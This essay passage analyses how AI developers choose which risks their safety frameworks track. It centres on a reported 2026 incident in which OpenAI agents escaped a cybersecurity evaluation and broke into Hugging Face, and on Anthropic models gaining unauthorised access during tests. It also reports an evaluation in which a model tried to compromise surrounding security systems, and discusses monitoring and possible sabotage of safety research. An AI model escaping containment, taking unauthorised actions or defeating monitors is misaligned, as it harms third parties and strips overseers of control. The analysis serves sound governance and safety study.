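In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that safety experts accused the company of skipping the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it had not demonstrated.

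The text gives both sides some support. The requirement is unconditional, which favours the critics. But safeguards are supposed to reduce the risks in the neighbouring column, and the only risk there of a model escaping control requires autonomy. The wording had already caused doubt in 2025, when ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the misalignment safeguards for High cyber models and added "probably".

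OpenAI interpreted the safeguard as depending on a capability for which it had set no threshold, so no test score could have shown that a model needed the safeguard. Its Frontier Governance Framework described treating models as if they had crossed a capability threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule this out. For autonomy, however, OpenAI took the fact that the capability hadn't been demonstrated as a reason not to apply the safeguard.

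### The breach and the promised rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The agents reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had issued the warning in February, told Nolan that the agents clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach shows the danger of requiring a safeguard for a capability without deciding how to detect that capability. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

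Even on the critics' reading, the safeguards might not have applied, because they were for internal deployment and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its main training runs, and did not cover every other use of tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model that escaped, so nobody was monitoring it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

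OpenAI had also deliberately left its safeguards for released products switched off to measure the models' full abilities, according to its first account of the breach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had recognised the risk and had the necessary safeguards, but its rules did not trigger them at that stage.

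Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model appeared to have reached it. Johnson agreed, but told Nolan that the definition left room for dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the breach had involved the most severe kind. OpenAI has said it assessed Sol as High. It deactivated the other model, a research prototype it had never meant to release.

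On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the breach. On 18 August, OpenAI cited the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards, and said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new edition of its Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Tracked Categories therefore seem to be the same three as in 2025, with long-range autonomy still a Research Category. It is also unclear who is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness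 team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has changed its practices much more than its list. It now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This rule covers tests like the one in July. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power this work needs. The company said in November that it trains frontier models without live internet access. When a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

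OpenAI now considers loss of control in its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but as a cybersecurity risk. For a model as capable as Astra, it considers both whether someone might misuse the model to cause severe cyber harm and whether the model might cause such harm by taking unauthorised actions. This covers a model that breaks into another company, but less clearly one that quietly sabotages the safety research it is helping with, because the sabotage involves no cyberattack. OpenAI's monitors might catch the sabotage, since they check for attempts to defeat safeguards, but the framework has no threshold for it.

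The breach may also make it easier for OpenAI to track this risk separately, because it gave the company an idea for a test. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they tried to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI had made a particular effort to get Astra to respect security restrictions. A model might also behave well in the test because it recognises the scenario, and behave differently elsewhere.

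### Whether the breach caused the changes

The dates help to separate the effects of the breach from those of the evidence about Astra.

| Change at OpenAI in 2026 | Date | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control appears on the list for regulators | 28 May | Legal requirements, since the breach came later |
| Pause in research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the breach | The breach, since the results on Astra came later |
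| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | 7 August | The results on Astra |
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August | The breach and the results on Astra |
| Promise of a new Preparedness Framework | 18 August | The breach and the results on Astra |
| Agreements with outside assessors | 16 November | A public pledge and an agreement with the White House, both after the breach |

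OpenAI's promise of a new framework is the hardest to attribute. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so Astra would have been a sufficient reason to rewrite it. (OpenAI ultimately designated Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing edition.) OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A company has an interest in looking prudent, but OpenAI's statement in the 2025 edition supports its claim.

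The February dispute allows a rough comparison, because critics made much the same complaint about misalignment safeguards before and after the breach. In February, OpenAI defended its reading of the framework. By August, it had extended its monitoring to the kind of test in which the breach occurred. The complaint alone can't explain this change. However, OpenAI's models had also become more capable in those six months, and the company might have extended its monitoring anyway. The breach probably brought the changes forward and directed them towards containment and monitoring during tests. The evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have left the framework alone is much weaker.

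A developer with equally capable models and no breach would make a better comparison. Anthropic doesn't qualify, because it disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations.

### What Anthropic and governments did

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have added a category of risk in response to the 2026 agent incidents. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said it decided this independently of any safety incidents. Anthropic also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

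OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise in September, and two months later the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they got less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

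The assessors could still influence which risks OpenAI recognises. The company hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This partly revives the search for unknown unknowns that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. But their first assignments concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. This work is unlikely to reveal that an assistant is slowly changing its users' opinions.

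California's SB 53 already covered loss of control, so the state did not need a new category, but the breach had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. In November, the state sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit brings the risk before the courts. If it succeeds, developers will have a financial reason to prevent such incidents even when they fall below the thresholds for a catastrophe.

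OpenAI has tried to influence how governments frame the breach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the breach to argue for stronger cyberdefence. OpenAI acknowledges that its models were misaligned, but also blames insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, and wants governments to help defenders get advanced AI. In Entman's terms, this framing broadens the cause from one developer's models to everyone's security, and makes AI products part of the remedy. This is partly justified, because the agents did exploit flaws in other people's software. OpenAI also asks governments to impose safety requirements on developers, so it isn't simply shifting the blame.

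Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a different kind of trigger. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, InfoCom reports. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding.

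A limit on general capability could cover risks that nobody has listed. But OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor a model, and an assistant that is easy to monitor could still slant its answers unnoticed if nobody checks for it. It would also be hard to measure whether a model has reached a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Pachocki admits that the scores are difficult to compare between developers and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

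### Risks that had no such event

OpenAI has not restored persuasion to its Tracked Categories, and nothing comparable to the July breach has pressured it to do so. When OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat it as a matter for society and regulators. Nuclear and radiological risks also seem to have stayed in the Research Categories.

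The new monitoring is poorly suited to detecting slow manipulation. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, whereas an assistant that slightly favours one side is still doing what its users asked. The monitoring also uses so much computing power that it could compete with research on other risks. Showing that it does would require comparing OpenAI's spending on persuasion research before and after July.

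The lack of an event may not be the only reason persuasion stayed off the list. OpenAI had already decided that it failed the criteria, and nothing since has obviously changed that. But the breach came nowhere near meeting the severity criterion either. It mattered because it suggested what more capable models might do, which is enough under Birkland's definition. A study that found a small shift in people's opinions after months with an assistant could give a similar warning, but somebody would first have to decide to run it, and its results would be easier to put aside than a call from a company whose systems an agent had just entered.

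Some slow or diffuse harms produce focusing events. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest linked the unreliability of facial recognition to an identifiable victim and a specific date. Biased recruitment software seldom produces a case like his, because rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved, let alone that it treated them differently from other applicants.

Catastrophic risks don't always produce an early warning either. The agents' breach was a fairly small accident that pointed to a larger danger, but the first attack using a pathogen designed with AI might itself be the catastrophe. And even if no model ever broke out of a test, people could hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back.

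## How to detect an exclusion and tell it from sound priority-setting

Leaving a risk off a list is often the right decision. Suppose a developer has 60 working days to test a model before release, and a good test of one dangerous capability takes 15 days. If it tracks four risks, it can test each properly. If it tracks twelve, it has only five days for each, and probably nobody will trust the results.

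In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones based a theory of policy change on the same constraint. They argued that top officials can attend to only a few subjects at a time and leave the rest to specialists, so policy on most subjects hardly changes for years, then changes abruptly when officials' attention returns. A body that refuses to set priorities still has limited attention, which then goes to whatever has a deadline and whoever complains loudest.

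A long list can also weaken a legal duty. A company that must assess forty risks can write two pages on each, and a regulator with a small staff will struggle to show which of the forty assessments were inadequate. Sometimes another body is better placed to handle a risk. A banking regulator knows more about unfair lending than an AI developer's biosecurity team, and if both must address it, each may leave the work to the other.

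These arguments justify a short list, but not leaving risks off it without explanation, because writing down why a risk is missing takes an hour, not 15 days. They also tend to rest on the assumption that a risk must be either fully tested or ignored, when someone could spend half a day a year checking whether it has become more serious. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, that check matters because a subject that loses officials' attention may not regain it for a long time.

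### Four checks

An outsider can test these justifications by asking four questions about any missing risk. Did anyone record a reason for leaving it out? Is another body actually handling it? Is there a date or condition for reviewing the decision? Would the criterion that excluded it also remove risks that stayed on the list if it were applied evenly?

A recorded reason shows that somebody considered the risk, and gives critics something to dispute. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, explicitly leaves nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks out of its safety policy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which SaferAI researchers graded twelve developers' policies, Cohere's reason is that research on these risks is immature and often lacks clear threat models. Anyone who knows of better research can point to it. A policy that records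 its reasons can still be poor, and Cohere's had the lowest overall score of the twelve, at 8%. A reason counts for more if the company wrote it down when it made the decision than if it gave the reason only after criticism.

One way to check whether another body covers a risk is to take a single case and ask who would have to open a file on it. If a woman complains that an AI assistant spent a year steering her towards one political party, and three offices each refer her to another, nobody covers the risk. To cover it, a body needs the power and the duty to act, and staff who do the work.

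A review needs a specific date, rather than "periodically", or a condition that somebody will notice has been met. A condition such as "if models become able to act on their own for days" works only if someone measures it. OpenAI's safeguard for long-range autonomy lacked that measurement.

An analyst can check whether a criterion was applied evenly, without inside information, by applying the criterion that excluded the missing risk to every risk on the list. If a listed risk fails, it may need to be removed too. If it should stay, the body has treated the missing risk more strictly and should explain why.

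A list can pass all four checks and still reflect poor judgment. Failing them shows the procedure was bad, but doesn't show that anyone suppressed the risk. Someone must also nominate a risk worth checking, because an infinite number of things are missing from any agenda, as Polsby pointed out in objecting to the theory of non-decisions.

### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop tracking persuasion is a good case for testing the checks, because the company published both the old and new lists.

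Persuasion only partly passes the first check. OpenAI recorded a reason for excluding it, that it doesn't fit the company's criteria, so OpenAI hadn't overlooked the risk. But it didn't show which of the five criteria persuasion fails. SaferAI found more generally that OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for including risks but don't explain why the excluded risks fail them. OpenAI did better with nuclear and radiological risks, for which it gave reasons that a nuclear physicist could dispute point by point.

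Other teams and rules cover the risk of ordinary persuasion much better than that of extreme persuasion, which a framework for severe risks would be expected to address. OpenAI left ordinary misuse to its investigators and usage rules. It also said in 2025 that it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, including their effects on users' emotional well-being, and that it worked on preventing bias in its products, so somebody there might notice an assistant that slants its answers. Outside the company, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. But OpenAI's 2023 threshold for extreme persuasion could have stopped a release, and the company has published no replacement for it.

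Persuasion fails the third check. OpenAI promises to review its Tracked Categories and Research Categories, but persuasion is in neither group. A review of the tracked list could bring it back, but nobody has to consider that by a set date or after a particular finding. The 2026 rewrite of the framework gives OpenAI an opportunity to reconsider persuasion, and outside organisations are to take part, according to The Next Web. But a cyberattack and a model's hacking skills prompted the rewrite, so the opportunity came about by luck.

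The check on even application can start with severity, because OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm. Under the same edition, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In its table of severe harms, OpenAI explains that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate at this level, and that the company will need to have made progress on safety and security by then. It describes no deaths or damage. OpenAI is right to want this kind of early warning, but a sudden jump in models' ability to persuade would be an early warning too.

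OpenAI could reply that self-improvement at the Critical level could lead to a loss of human control, which is worse than anything persuasion would do by itself. That is a fair point about severity, but it doesn't explain why self-improvement may qualify through later steps while persuasion has to cause severe harm directly.

The requirement that a harm be net new raises a similar problem. OpenAI describes a larger volume of existing cyberattacks as one danger at the High level for cybersecurity. If greater scale makes an old kind of attack net new, it should do the same for propaganda.

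Persuasion is hard to measure, which is a better reason to treat it differently, but researchers can measure some of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared language models in a scenario where they tried to change people's opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded about 63% of the time and pushed opinion the wrong way about 15% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, succeeded 41% of the time and pushed opinion the wrong way 28% of the time. The gap is clear enough to show that the test measures something, although it can't show whether either model could swing an election. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework, so at least one of OpenAI's main competitors thought the risk could go in one. It was the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four areas that SaferAI looked for, the others being cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction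 and automated AI research.

None of this proves that persuasion should be a Tracked Category, or that OpenAI had a bad motive for dropping it. The easiest fix would be to make persuasion a Research Category and specify a test result that would move it to Tracked. thezvi reports that an evaluation of OpenAI's argument by o3, one of the company's own models, included much the same recommendation and described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". A chatbot's output is weak evidence, but the change would require very little of OpenAI.

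### Six ways to look for missing risks

Persuasion was easy to nominate because OpenAI had once tracked it, but other missing risks take more work to find. The table describes six methods for finding them, which also supply much of the evidence that the checks require.

| Method | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing drafts | Line up the versions and list every risk that someone added, removed, moved or redefined, with the stated reason | Dated changes, including unexplained ones | Assuming that whatever happened just before a change caused it |
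| Matching submissions to the final text | Record what each group asked for, then check which requests the drafters granted | Success rates for each type of group | Crediting a group with a change that the drafters had already planned |
| Matching incidents to categories | Have two raters assign a sample of incidents to the list's categories or to "none" | Groups of harms that fit no category | Overlooking harms too slow or too unprecedented to appear as incidents |
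| Comparing similar jurisdictions or firms | Find risks that one body covers and a similar body doesn't | Absences that need an explanation | Treating copied lists as independent judgments |
| Reviewing staff concerns and refused proposals | Read the proposals and replies, and find out what happened to each risk afterwards | Risks that one person raised and another stopped | Missing what people never proposed because they expected a refusal |
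| Independent listing by outsiders | Have outsiders list the risks without seeing the official list | New risks, and a count of shared ones | Choosing outsiders who think like the insiders |

**Comparing drafts** takes little effort and can reveal important changes. SaferAI notes that xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability. Miranda Bogen had worried about similar timing when OpenAI dropped persuasion. xAI may have had a good technical reason for the change, but SaferAI points out that without a change log and a justification, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate revision from a weakened commitment.

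A comparison should also cover the testing rules, because changing them can affect every risk on the list. When OpenAI released the 2025 edition of its framework, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune reported that he was still happy overall that the company had updated the framework.

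**Matching submissions** to changes in the text takes much longer. The EU's code of practice attracted more than 1,100 submissions over three rounds, and nobody seems to have published a full comparison. Simple success rates would be misleading, because some requests ask for more than others. If the drafters granted 12 of 20 requests from companies and 6 of 20 from civil rights groups, the reason might be favouritism, or it might be that the companies mostly asked for clearer wording and the civil rights groups for new duties. A researcher should therefore compare requests of similar size, and concentrate on those where the groups wanted opposite things. Repeated submissions could also distort the comparison. Wei and colleagues include "information overload", in which companies flood officials with similar material, among the ways industry can influence policy.

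**Matching incidents** works best for harms that people already suffer. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database contains more than 3,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. If an analyst sampled 200 of them and 30 fitted none of a regulator's categories, the regulator should be able to say who deals with those 30. The same result would mean less for a developer that deliberately tracks only mass-casualty risks. The method can support the complaint that present harms are left out, but it can hardly support the complaint that future catastrophes are, because the database has no entries for catastrophes that have never happened.

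SaferAI compared twelve AI developers using 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the developers monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they had chosen them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which may have influenced the framework or the score.

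Comparing companies is useful because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical if a competitor has made it. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, but a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have reached 47%. Comparison doesn't help when every company has the same weakness. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk, so none showed that the others could do much better. SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% on this because OpenAI's framework uses expert testers to check whether a model has crossed a known threshold, not to find unknown dangers.

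SaferAI graded only what companies had written, not what they did. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. This process makes the scores more consistent but doesn't measure how far independent raters would have agreed. Readers can use the MIT AI Risk Initiative's coverage map to compare far more documents, though most are American.

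Refused proposals would be the best evidence of gatekeeping, but outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, and the group's decisions and reasoning. An auditor with access to these records might be able to work out why the group rejected a proposal. The channel for staff to report violations is less promising, because omitting a risk from a list doesn't violate anything. Even where records like OpenAI's exist, it's often unclear who would review them, because seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

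For government rules, Wei and colleagues recommend independent reviews and better access for people outside industry, particularly early in the process. Early access would lead people to make some proposals they otherwise wouldn't, since it's easier to suggest a risk before anyone has a draft to defend.

**Independent listing** has not been fully tried in AI, but Slattery and colleagues came close by combining other people's lists. They extracted 1,612 risks from 65 classifications and sorted them into 24 groups. On average, a classification mentioned risks from only 8 groups, and the broadest covered 19. Some were narrow on purpose, so not every gap is an oversight, but anyone who relies on a single list will probably miss a great deal.

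AI welfare was the rarest group, appearing in 3% of the documents (about two of the 65). A reader who picked ten of the documents at random would have had roughly a 71% chance of missing it. Slattery and colleagues found some of their documents by following references and by asking people who had written documents they already had. This is efficient, but it favours work those writers know about.

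### Estimating how many risks are missing

A combined list doesn't show how many risks are missing from all its sources. Statisticians approach this kind of problem with capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a whole population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Researchers have used it to estimate how many people died in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000, because no single list of victims was complete.

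Imagine that two teams list the risks of the same AI system without consulting each other. The first team lists 40 risks, the second lists 30, and 20 risks are on both lists. The first team has therefore found 20 of the second team's 30 risks, or two-thirds. If it has also found two-thirds of all the risks there are, its 40 risks are two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = first list × second list / shared risks = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

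The teams have listed 50 different risks between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing from both lists. This figure is rough because chance alone could easily move it by five or six.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

| Shared risks | Estimated total | Different risks listed | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 27 | 44 | 43 | 1 |

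An overlap of 27 risks may mean that the teams have found nearly everything, or that they think about risk in the same way. Suppose there are really 60 risks, but both teams think of safety as preventing sudden accidents and so overlook 15 of them. Two lists of 40 and 30 drawn at random from the other 45 would share about 27. The estimate of 44 is then close to the 45 risks the teams were able to see. It implies that they missed one risk, when they actually missed 17.

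The estimate of 120 could also be too high. If one team consists of security engineers and the other of discrimination lawyers, their lists may share only 10 risks because the teams looked for different kinds of risk.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in Gaza, sets out four assumptions behind the classic version: the population doesn't change between lists, every member has the same chance of appearing on a list and that chance isn't close to zero, the lists are independent, and nobody makes mistakes when matching them. Lists of AI risks can violate all four. A new model may create risks after the first team has finished its list. Matching mistakes are also likely, because one team may call a risk "unfair treatment" and the other may call it "discrimination". If the analyst failed to match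 5 of the 20 risks that appear on both lists, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80.

The assumption of equal chances is also unrealistic, since some risks are much better known than others. Slattery and colleagues' figures can be used to test how much this matters, because the number of groups is known to be 24. Judging by how often each group appeared, a typical document covered about 8.5 of them. If two such documents covered groups independently, but with popular groups more likely to appear, they would share about 3.6. The estimated total would be 8.5 × 8.5 / 3.6, or about 20. Differences in popularity alone would therefore make the estimate about four groups too low.

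Analysts can correct some of this by making separate estimates for different kinds of risk. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for capture-recapture, gives the example of hospital lists that aren't independent overall but that analysts can treat as independent once they account for location. The same approach might work for two teams that both know more about technical risks than social ones.

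| Kind of risk | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 25 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Social | 15 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| All risks in one calculation | 40 | 30 | 23 | 52 |

The separate estimates add up to 60, whereas the single calculation gives 52. Under the separate estimates, most of the missing risks are social, so the teams would know where to look next. But the estimate for social risks is fragile because it depends on only three shared risks. It would be 45 with two shared risks and about 23 with four.

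Using more than two lists also helps, because an analyst can then see which teams tend to find the same things. But as *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) explains, the result still depends crucially on how well a model fitted to recorded cases also describes the unrecorded ones. Nobody can check this directly, and the number of possible models grows rapidly with the number of lists.

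No one seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI risks, but the closest existing use, in quality control, suggests how to organise one. Two inspectors examine the same goods, and the calculation needs the number of defects found by only the first, by only the second, and by both. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers an alternative, though probably a less precise one, for cases where nobody recorded how many defects both inspectors found. A standards committee or safety team should therefore keep its members' original lists, because a merged list alone doesn't show which risks more than one member identified.

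It should also choose teams that differ from each other and treat a reassuring estimate as a minimum, because a risk that nobody on either team could have thought of will not appear on either list or affect the estimate. For example, if two Western teams had never heard of caste bias, no statistical analysis of their lists would reveal it, but a third team from India might well have put it near the top of its list.
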